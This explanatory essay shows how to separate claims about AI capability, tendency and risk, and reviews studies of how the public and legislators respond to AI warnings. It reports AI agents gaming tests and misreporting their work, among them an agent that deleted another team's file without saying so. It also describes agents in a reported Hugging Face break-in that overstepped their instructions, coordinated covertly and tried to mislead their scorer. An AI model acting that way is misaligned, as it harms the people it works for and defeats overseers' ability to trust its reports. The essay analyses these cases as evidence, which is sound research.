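Many people object to putting any number on an unprecedented event. A figure such as 0.2 extra successes a year looks like a measurement, but it may be the product of three guesses. There is no record of AI-enabled catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Murray and colleagues accept that scarce data makes their models hard to check, and Anterola and colleagues describe the inputs to their own cyber model as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

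The main reply is that describing a risk in words still involves guessing. Someone who calls a risk "significant" has also judged how many people will try, how much the model helps and how well the filters work, but readers can't see those judgements or dispute them one by one. Mistakes are also much easier to find in a numerical prediction than in a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Murray and colleagues point out that if a model of cybercrime predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures stay flat, a review can find the mistake.

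Stating confidence in numbers can also expose a weak argument. Barrett and colleagues took seven components from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and asked how confident one must be in each to be 95 per cent confident in the whole. If the components are independent and all must hold, the answer is 99.3 per cent. With 95 per cent confidence in each, confidence in the whole is only about 70 per cent. Readers would probably miss this drop if they were told only "we are confident" about each component.

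The reply works best for frequent harms such as fraud, because new data arrive each year. It is weaker for a disaster expected once in a thousand years, because no one can observe long enough to check the estimate. Even then, people can test some of the steps, such as whether filters stop 90 per cent of attempts to get round them. Where nobody has evidence for any step, it is better to give no number, as Anterola and colleagues do for biology.

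A number is also likely to lose its range as people repeat it, so the range belongs in the same sentence, along with where it came from. With more invented figures, the tester's warning might become:

There is probably about a one in 50 chance that a criminal gang will use this model, with its present filters, to shut down the hospital's computers for at least a day in the next twelve months. The chance could be anywhere from one in 200 to one in 20. Without AI, the chance of such a shutdown would be about one in 60. A shutdown would delay hundreds of operations. These figures are the judgement of three security specialists, whose only test results were for the model's ability to break into networks.

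## Sorting statements that mix capability and risk

The tester's warning to the hospital is five sentences long, and a newspaper might shorten it to "This model is a dangerous hacker and nobody should release it." That sentence makes several claims that each need different evidence, and a reader can separate them in four steps.

1. Split the statement into assertions that could be true or false independently.
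2. Label each one as a definition, a capability, a tendency, an event, a risk or a recommendation.
3. Ask what evidence would support each one.
4. Write down the steps that the speaker left unsaid.

An event is something that has already happened, such as the eleven break-ins, and records can establish it. A recommendation is a statement about what someone should do. It usually depends on a risk claim and a judgement about what burdens the proposed action would create and who would bear them.

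In the newspaper's version, "hacker" could mean that the model can break into networks, which the tester's exercise supports for networks like the ones she used. The word could also mean that the model breaks into networks unasked, but her exercise isn't evidence of that, because she told the model to break in. "Dangerous" is a risk claim, and "nobody should release it" is a recommendation. The unstated assumptions are that somebody would use the model against a real network, that the developer's filters wouldn't stop them, and that attackers would gain more from the model than defenders. Someone who rejects the recommendation may be disputing any of these.

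A single event is better evidence of a capability than of a tendency, since a model may do something once and hardly ever again.

### Eight statements from 2025 and 2026

The same steps work on published statements. Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026), in *A natural language interface for everyday life*, quote OpenAI's description of GPT-5 from their collection of AI marketing. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes a 2025 podcast by David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI. Lockwood quotes a line from Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. Two statements come from organisations that test models. One is in Scale AI's *Fortress* (2025), which examines whether models refuse harmful requests, and the other is in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026). VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI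 builders are telling us plainly*, quote what Amodei and OpenAI's co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, published on 30 November 2026. The last statement is from Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI safety, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

| Statement | Labels | Evidence it needs | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025: GPT-5 "puts expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" | Capability | Comparisons with experts, field by field | Which experts, and at which tasks |
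| Sacks, 2025: worries about AI are "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for" | Risk | A stated level of worry, set against the evidence | Which level, and whether missing evidence means low risk |
| Scale AI, 2025: the "Average Risk Score" measures a "propensity to generate potentially harmful content" | Definition of a score, which measures a tendency | Models' answers to harmful requests | Whether the content would help anyone do harm |
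| Amodei, January 2026: in perhaps one to two years, AI "autonomously builds the next" generation | Capability, as a forecast | Trends in how much research AI does unaided | Whether anyone would let it, and what harm would follow |
| *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, February 2026: "strategic deception" and "self-replication" are among the frontier risks | Tendency and capability, under the name of risk | A separate test of each | Who would get hurt, and how |
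| Altman and Brockman, November 2026: AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" | Risk | An account of how people would lose control | Why "perfectly aligned" AI would then do harm |
| Amodei, November 2026: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" | Recommendation, resting on a prediction | Records of how companies treat voluntary and legal rules | That the danger justifies making everyone comply |
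| Gray Swan, December 2026: cheating on small tasks "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher" | Tendency, then risk | Tests of the same models at higher stakes | What the cheating would damage |

Sacks and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. In the same podcast, Sacks called loss of control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", so the two disagree about how likely these harms are and how soon they might happen.

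Altman and Brockman begin their sentence by supposing that developers succeed in building "perfectly aligned AI", meaning AI with the tendencies they intended. Evidence about how today's models behave, good or bad, therefore neither supports nor refutes the sentence. Readers have to supply the missing step in the argument. It might be that people couldn't confirm that such a system was aligned, or couldn't correct it if they changed their minds about what they wanted, and either would be a serious argument.

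### Four troublesome words

"Dangerous capability" names an ability by its worst use. An AI that finds unknown flaws in software can help an attacker break in, or help the owner fix the flaw first. Inside a company, the phrase is useful shorthand for abilities that call for extra precautions. As Samadi explains, OpenAI's framework covers the ability and the safeguards in separate reports, so a journalist who sees only the report on the ability can't tell whether the model is dangerous. "The model can find unknown flaws in software, which attackers could exploit" is longer than "dangerous capability" but much clearer.

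"Safe" can mean that a model is incapable of doing harm, that it refuses to, or that something outside it, such as a filter, prevents the harm. Better tools may make an incapable model capable, a clever prompt may get a model past its refusals, and a filter may fail. The difference matters most for models that people can download and run themselves, because the developer's filters may not come with them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* quotes Gray Swan's chief scientist, Zico Kolter, as saying that someone hosting such a model wants to know it has "reasonable alignment built in".

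Even a single organisation's tests may not identify a safest model. On Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheats least, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon is best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Attackers given 15 tries compromised Argon 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for the most vulnerable model, an Nvidia model.

"Deceptive" can describe an ability or a tendency. A good poker player can deceive people but may never lie away from the table. Instructing a model to bluff tests the ability, while the tendency appears only when the model could reach its goal either honestly or dishonestly. Stating whom the model deceives also helps, since misleading a scoring program is different from misleading a person.

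"Autonomous" can describe what an AI is able to do without help or whether it would accept orders. Amodei uses "autonomously" in the first sense, for building a new AI without help. Sacks uses the second sense in a remark that Freedom Bunker also quotes, complaining that Anthropic's written principles for its model Claude stress its being "autonomous and free of human control". An AI could be autonomous in only the first sense, just as a night nurse works for hours without supervision and still follows the doctor's instructions. A writer can avoid the ambiguity by using "works for days without help" for the first sense and "acts without permission" for the second.

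### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Gray Swan launched its tracker on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test of cheating, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

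GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. The rate was 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These rates measure a model's tendency to cheat, not how well it could cheat if asked. Astra might be the most skilled cheat among the models. To find out, a tester would have to tell every model to cheat and count how often each did so without being caught.

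The rates aren't risk estimates either, because they leave out how often a model has the chance to cheat and how much damage each instance does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company's payment system gives a model 10,000 chances a month to cheat, and each instance costs $1,000. At a rate of 0.8 per cent, the model cheats 80 times and causes $80,000 of damage. Another company's model formats slides and has 100 chances a month to cheat, and each instance costs $10. At 62.8 per cent, it cheats about 63 times and causes $630 of damage, less than a hundredth of the damage from the model with the lower rate.

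Gray Swan's inference from small tasks to larger problems is plausible, since a model that learned in training to pass checks without doing the work may do the same elsewhere. But important tasks often come with clearer prohibitions and closer monitoring, which might reduce cheating. Testers could settle this by running the same scenario several times and changing only the stakes.

Measurements of cheating also depend on catching it. The American standards agency NIST cautions that its figures on cheating in AI tests represent what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. A model that is good at hiding its cheating will get a lower rate, so an ability can distort the measurement of a tendency. A tendency to cheat can also distort the measurement of an ability. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's institute AISI, reports cheating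 in all of the institute's capability evaluations. It warns that a model may appear to have completed a difficult task when it has only exploited a weakness in the test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, also began with cheating on a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the incident for METR and the safety research group Redwood Research. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the text the models wrote as they reasoned. Here, words such as "believed" are shorthand for patterns in that text.

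The events are fairly clear. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

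Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the scoring system would check how they had obtained the answers, so they looked for ways to fool it. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly to find out how the scoring worked. Most had already stopped running by 13 July, when Hugging Face locked out the rest. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

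The attack is strong evidence of ability, because it succeeded against a real company's working systems. But it shows what a large group of agents could do, some of them running for days, and Wijk and colleagues think the group did things no single agent could have done. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyberattacks deliberately switched off. "ChatGPT can hack Hugging Face" would be a poor summary, because nobody tested ChatGPT.

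The evidence about tendency is more disturbing. The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified flaw, and in many transcripts they acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, though one refused to take part and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. At most six considered alerting a person, and none did. The agents often tried to mislead the automated scorer but seldom reasoned about misleading people, so whether they were "deceptive" depends on whether the scorer counts as a victim.

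The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents using the message board at the height of the attack took part, but no more than a few per cent of all the agents OpenAI launched did. The first figure covers agents that had already found the board, many of them after getting an impossible task, while the second includes thousands that never had the opportunity to join. Neither figure measures how likely a model is to attack a company during ordinary work.

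Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. The counts of messages and participants are probably more reliable than the accounts of motive.

Their report gives no estimate of future harm. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and they didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. METR considers this last question essential, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists it among the questions for a full inquiry, which METR expects would take weeks or months.

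According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued in September that more capable agents behaving in the same way could do far more damage. He warned that within six to twelve months they might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. That warning combines a forecast of ability, an assumption that the tendency will persist, and an estimate of severity without a probability. The incident best supports the assumption, because it shows that a model trained by a leading company had the tendency in July. It supports the date and the amount much less.

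Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". David Sacks was more hopeful. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that customers punish unpredictable models, so after the attack it was "simply good business" for developers to trade some power for reliability. The two agree about what happened but disagree about what developers will do next.

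### Warnings read as advertisements

A company that warns about its own product also implies that the product is powerful. Zhang and colleagues survey scholars who describe talk of AI as a mixture of promises and threats that demoralises workers and excites investors. On this view, even gloomy predictions rest on the assumption that AI is here to stay, which helps to justify spending more on it. Zhang and colleagues' own argument is about what such talk does for the industry, and they say it holds whether the claims are true, false or exaggerated, so it can't show that any particular warning is false.

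The usual historical example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Citing concerns about misuse such as fake news and spam, OpenAI first released only a small version, then larger ones in stages, and finally the full model in November. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which notes that Amodei led the research team behind GPT-2, describes this as the start of a pattern that developers have repeated ever since.

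OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 combined a capability claim (the model wrote convincing text), a risk claim (people would misuse it) and a decision to delay releasing the full model. The capability claim was easy to check. No serious misuse of GPT-2 became apparent, which counts somewhat against the risk claim, though a precaution against an unlikely harm will usually look unnecessary afterwards. The great deal of publicity OpenAI received is compatible with a cynical motive, but a sincere warning would have attracted it too.

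Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, rejects the charge that Amodei stokes fear to protect his market position and sees someone who feels obliged to describe what he thinks is coming. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, also takes Amodei's worries at face value, because one can find faults in his plan without doubting his motives.

A motive does affect how much a warning is worth as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

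odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it isn't)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is real. If a company would warn 90 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't, its warning should raise the reader's estimate to 69 per cent. If the company profits from warnings and would issue one 60 per cent of the time even without a danger, the estimate should rise only to 27 per cent. If the reader discovers that the warning is pure marketing, and the company would have issued it just as often either way, it is no evidence for or against the danger, and the estimate should return to 20 per cent.

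### Amodei's essay of November 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out its five principles for legislation covering companies at or near the frontier:

- they would have to assess risks before training, internal use and release;
- a government agency or licensed third party would test and audit them;
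- independent evaluators would work inside them with access close to an employee's;
- they would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one;
- officials could block a model whose safeguards didn't match its abilities.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote him as arguing that audits and tests are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites a precedent: the American board that once regulated airlines never approved a new trunk carrier in 40 years.

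The charge combines a claim about costs, a prediction about competition and an accusation about motive. The claim about costs is surely right for some companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04 per cent of a company's revenue at $50 billion and 10 per cent at $200 million. But Amodei's principles cover only companies at or near the frontier, so the small custom models would be exempt unless Congress drafted the law more broadly. The prediction about competition is more convincing for a young company that is trying to catch up with Anthropic and would pay the same costs out of much less money. Sacks and Amodei could both be right, because a law can reduce a real danger and also protect the companies that asked for it.

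Readers can judge much of the essay without determining Amodei's motives. The table uses assertions reported by TechTrenches, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) and TheZvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

| Assertion in the essay | Label | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic moved the start of its next training run from November to January | Event | Its October share prospectus disclosed a delay of over a month, but nobody outside saw the original date |
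| For 14 days, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model to make future models more capable | Recommendation it has adopted for itself | Nothing yet, though an evaluator inside the company could inspect the records |
| Leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart | Capability, as a comparison | Release dates and test results |
| AI may be able to build its own successor "in the near future" | Capability, as a forecast | The trend, through studies such as METR's, but not the forecast itself, which has no date |
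| With the right choices, people can make the risks of AI "very small" | Risk | The safety arguments that companies publish |
| Congress should require a wait of 60 to 90 days | Recommendation | The assertions it depends on, and the cost of waiting |

TechTrenches believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But it objects that only Anthropic can say when the delay should end, and that products continued to ship on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay. Some funds had to buy them that day because an index was adding them, so the rise may suggest, but doesn't establish, that investors didn't see the delay as seriously harmful to the company.

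The fifth assertion deserves as much suspicion as the warnings. A company that builds AI needs people to believe AI can be built safely, so this reassurance benefits Anthropic at least as much as any warning does. TheZvi, who thinks Amodei's proposals don't go far enough, complains that Amodei asserts this claim without really arguing for it.

The essay also answers one of the critics' factual points. In September, Townhall observed that Amodei's first essay on the subject did not mention product liability, which could cost Anthropic much more than audits. The November essay proposes keeping existing liability and states that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". It also proposes that federal law leave states free to go further in most areas.

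Anthropic's lobbying hasn't always matched this. TechTrenches describes a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress, which Politico reported in October. It would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and critics said it would displace parts of California's SB 53. An Anthropic policy lead soon promised to revise that part of the draft. The November essay doesn't name a bill for the proposed waiting period, so the next frontier safety draft Anthropic supports will be better evidence of what it wants there.

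## How audiences respond to capability and risk messages

The model tester's warning is meant to help the hospital make a good decision, even if it decides to do nothing, whereas Amodei wrote his November essay to get Congress to pass a law. The essay would fail if every reader understood it and still opposed the law.

### Informing, inviting a reply and winning support

The US National Research Council's *Improving Risk Communication* (1989) counts a risk message as successful if it does what its sender wanted, but counts risk communication as successful only if the people who have to decide understand the matter well enough to choose. An anti-drugs campaign that relies on famous athletes may keep teenagers off heroin without teaching them anything about it. Someone who knows all the dangers of smoking and still smokes has made an informed choice, even though the anti-smoking campaign has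 failed.

The Council places techniques of influence on a spectrum from pure information to deception. Without saying anything false, speakers can highlight some facts, frame them, compare a risk with a familiar one, quote authorities or appeal to emotion. Some highlighting is unavoidable, because no readable message can include everything. In one experiment on framing, people heard about a vaccine that cut the chance of a disease from 20 to 10 per cent. They liked it less when told it was effective in half of cases than when told it was fully effective against one of two equally common strains.

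The National Research Council describes risk communication as an interactive process instead of a one-way message from experts. In its example, a company wanted to build a hazardous waste plant in Greensboro, North Carolina, where another firm had recently failed to get one approved. The plant's manager asked the fire department and local environmentalists what worried them, and changed the plans. The final public hearing lasted 15 minutes. The decision scientist Baruch Fischhoff argues that scientists need such conversations to fulfil their duty to inform, because otherwise they would not know what their audience needs to learn. The tester might also have to revise her estimate of one in fifty if she asked the hospital's technicians about their backups.

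An effort to inform people needs a test of whether they understood, an effort to learn from them needs a test of whether the speaker learned anything, and an effort to persuade them needs a test of whether support rose. Most experiments on AI messages have measured concern and support, so they are better evidence about whether messages persuade than about whether they inform.

### Dates, outlooks and themes

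Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people would demand action on AI if they knew how soon it might affect them, as campaigners often assume. In their experiment on 2,440 US adults, summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology but didn't change their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Earlier dates generally had no more effect than later ones.

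According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible. Menon and Zhang didn't test that explanation. A significant result for only one of the three dates also doesn't establish that their effects differed. The survey took place in March 2024, when few people had seen AI do much skilled work.

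Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found clearer but short-lived effects on policy views. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from a fictitious politician, and the rest read none. Among those who read none, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. In each statement the politician also promised policies to match its outlook, so the promise may have caused some of the change.

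The pessimistic statement had no significant effect on people's willingness to sign a petition, and the other two statements lowered it by 3 to 3.5 points. Almost 43 per cent of participants said they would sign, but only about 3 per cent did. When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again a couple of months later, the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. A follow-up of that size would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect but could easily have missed an effect half as large.

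Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which warnings people find most compelling. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Of the six themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second and extinction last, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth.

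This method ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether the winner changed anyone's mind or whether the loser would have persuaded people on its own. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can lower a theme's average. A line about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real pulled down the score for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Messages about extinction might score better with other wording, though Trippenbach and colleagues think the theme matters more than the style.

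Some people also object that warnings about extinction distract from harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found no such effect. According to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, they ran three online experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Concern about current problems stayed high even after people read dramatic warnings. A campaign can therefore mention both extinction and current harms, even if extinction wins it few new supporters.

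### Making a distant risk feel close

Warnings about jobs and children may do well because people can picture the harm in their own lives. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make less familiar risks as easy to picture. It uses a person's circumstances to write the opening of a story in which the event happens to them, then suggests phrases as they continue it. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites, so neither was about the risks of AI.

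Co-writing a story made the risks feel closer than reading an expert's story did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations in the two experiments. An effect of that size would move an average reader to about the 64th percentile. The effect on policy views was 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites, but the policy questions also differed between the experiments, so the topic may not explain the whole difference. In the first experiment, as in Menon and Zhang's, people's sense of the risk changed more than their views on what to do about it.

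Co-writing tended to have more effect on people who knew little about the topic. Newcomers' views also shifted most at a Harvard book event in March 2026, where Nate Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, in a session of about an hour that included questions and counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares each person's answers before and after the event for 89 of the roughly 180 attendees. They estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies went largely unimpeded. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

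The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the attendees didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but attendees were choosing between seven ranges, and this was a move from one range to the next.

The attendees had chosen to hear a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate before the talk was already 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no control group, and one of its two investigators was the speaker. Attendees may have felt some pressure to agree with him, and nobody asked them again later. The event shows that an interested audience may raise its estimates by a few points after an hour of argument, but it is very weak evidence about the general public.

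### Describing AI without a warning

Fewer researchers have tested what happens when people learn only what AI is or what it can do. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) covers work with 8,255 Americans, most of whom took part in survey experiments in 2022 and 2023. Those experiments tested messages about bias in AI, so they have little bearing on catastrophic risks. In a smaller pilot that is more relevant to definitions, 250 people answered nine questions about AI, each received a one-sentence definition, and they then answered the questions again. The definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data.

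FrameWorks concluded that reading a definition of AI was enough to improve people's understanding, and 21 per cent of participants said it had changed theirs. The pilot had no group without a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions twice. One question was whether AI can think and reason just like humans. The right answer is less obvious for today's models, and a definition that mentions only patterns in data may lead people to underestimate them.

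Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, came closest to testing descriptions and warnings separately. They randomly assigned people to read one of five sets of articles and analysed 815 responses. Four sets explained language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or mechanical wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think", and the other used "the mechanisms behind them" instead. The fifth set warned of catastrophic dangers. Before and after reading, people answered questions on topics such as losing control of AI and the effectiveness of safety tests.

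The human-like wording had little or no immediate effect, while the warnings changed people's views substantially. However, the first comparison tested a difference in style, since both versions described the systems as having much the same abilities. The warnings and the explanations came from different articles, so they differed in much more than whether they mentioned danger. Hou and colleagues also excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which removed 3 per cent of the group that read the warnings and 19 per cent of another group. The remaining readers in each group may not have been equally attentive.

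Two other experiments showed people what AI can do without adding a warning. Battiston and colleagues describe one in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The video affected support for restrictive policies, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) studied 1,041 working-age adults in Britain. Those who used generative AI did not feel more at risk and became more positive about the technology, yet they showed more support for progressive social policy. Seeing what AI can do may therefore change people's policy views without making them feel more at risk.

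### Company leaders' warnings and a real incident

People who hear a warning want a reason to believe it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to a script. In July, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

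In August the script instead described the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The risk had sounded speculative in July, but now it sounded real. Engagious reports that the new argument had a sizeable persuasive effect and worked with both conservatives and liberals.

One likely reason is that listeners have to trust the person giving a warning, and many people suspect company leaders of advertising their products. An incident provides evidence that listeners can weigh for themselves, but it doesn't show how likely anything worse is. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A vivid incident may therefore correct the belief that AI would never do such a thing, but also lead people to expect more disasters than the evidence warrants.

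This is qualitative research, and Engagious doesn't say how many people took part. The August script also differed in other ways that could have helped. It acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, which participants liked much better.

The incident may also have changed beliefs more than support for policies. Even in July, participants supported all six proposed measures, including a "kill switch" and government testing, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. A campaign for government testing might therefore win more votes by explaining the tests than by spending most of its time on catastrophe.

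### Legislators

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to test whether legislators want expert information more than stories. They emailed about 7,300 US state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank.

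The stories increased engagement by 30 per cent compared with the background email, and the expert information increased it by about as much. This is a relative increase, so if 10 legislators in 100 had responded to the background email, 13 would have responded to a story. Engagement meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. It did not depend on whether an email stressed the economic or the ethical side of AI. The experiment therefore measured what attracts legislators' attention, but not what they learn or how they vote.

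ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, has kept using extinction risk as a theme, although it did worst with the public. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez gives the campaign's own account of 140 introductory briefings in Britain between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. She asked people to support a statement whose first sentence mentions the risk of extinction from AI. Several staff members and MPs had told her that nobody would put their name to a statement containing that word, but more than 100 parliamentarians eventually did.

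This shows that the word doesn't make support impossible, but not that it helped, because ControlAI didn't try a version without it. The sentence also cites Nobel Prize winners and the heads of AI companies, and the statement later praises specialised AI for its benefits to medicine and growth. Other parliamentarians' names mattered too. García Martínez found the first ten supporters the hardest to win, and after 40 or 50, supporters began to introduce their colleagues.

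Her results are compatible with the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, because a parliamentarian in a private meeting can ask questions for half an hour, while someone taking a survey spends a few seconds on each message. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem, and since then she has brought up practical next steps much earlier.

### Whether capability or risk persuades more

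Nobody can yet say whether capability messages or risk messages are more persuasive, because most of these studies either test only one kind or combine the two.

| Study | What the researchers varied | What this separates |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Zhang | The date of a forecast | Timing only, since every forecast combined a new ability with lost jobs |
| Battiston and colleagues | A politician's outlook and promises | Neither, because each statement mixed abilities, harms and policies |
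| Trippenbach and colleagues | The theme of a warning | One risk from another |
| Anelli and colleagues | A video of AI doing the viewer's own work | Capability, with no risk message for comparison |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Use of generative AI | Capability, with no risk message for comparison |
| Hou and colleagues | The style of a description, and a separate warning | Style from warning, though the articles differed in other ways |
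| Engagious | Leaders' warnings or an incident | Neither, because the incident is evidence of both ability and tendency |

The studies suggest that a warning can change what people say they believe right after reading it, but often changes their policy views less, and perhaps only for a few weeks. Demonstrations of what AI can do can also change policy views. The sizes of these effects can't be compared reliably because the studies used different people, questions and years.

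An experiment with four groups could test how readers respond to each kind of claim. Everyone would read a short text about a hospital's computers, and the first group would read nothing else. The second group would also read the tester's capability claim about her practice networks, the third would read her risk claim about the hospital, including its probabilities, and the fourth would read both. Because the risk claim suggests that the model has some ability, the researchers would also have to ask readers what they thought the model could do.

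The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share who support a bill to test such models.

| | No risk claim | Risk claim |
|---|---|---|
| **No capability claim** | 50% | 55% |
| **Capability claim** | 54% | 64% |

Here the risk claim adds 5 points on its own and 10 points among people who have also read the capability claim. The difference between those two effects is:

(64 − 54) − (55 − 50) = 5 points

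None of the existing studies can show that evidence of ability makes a warning more convincing. A study would need about 3,100 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average effect of 5 points from either a capability claim or a risk claim. It would need about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two effects, which is more than Battiston and colleagues had in three countries.

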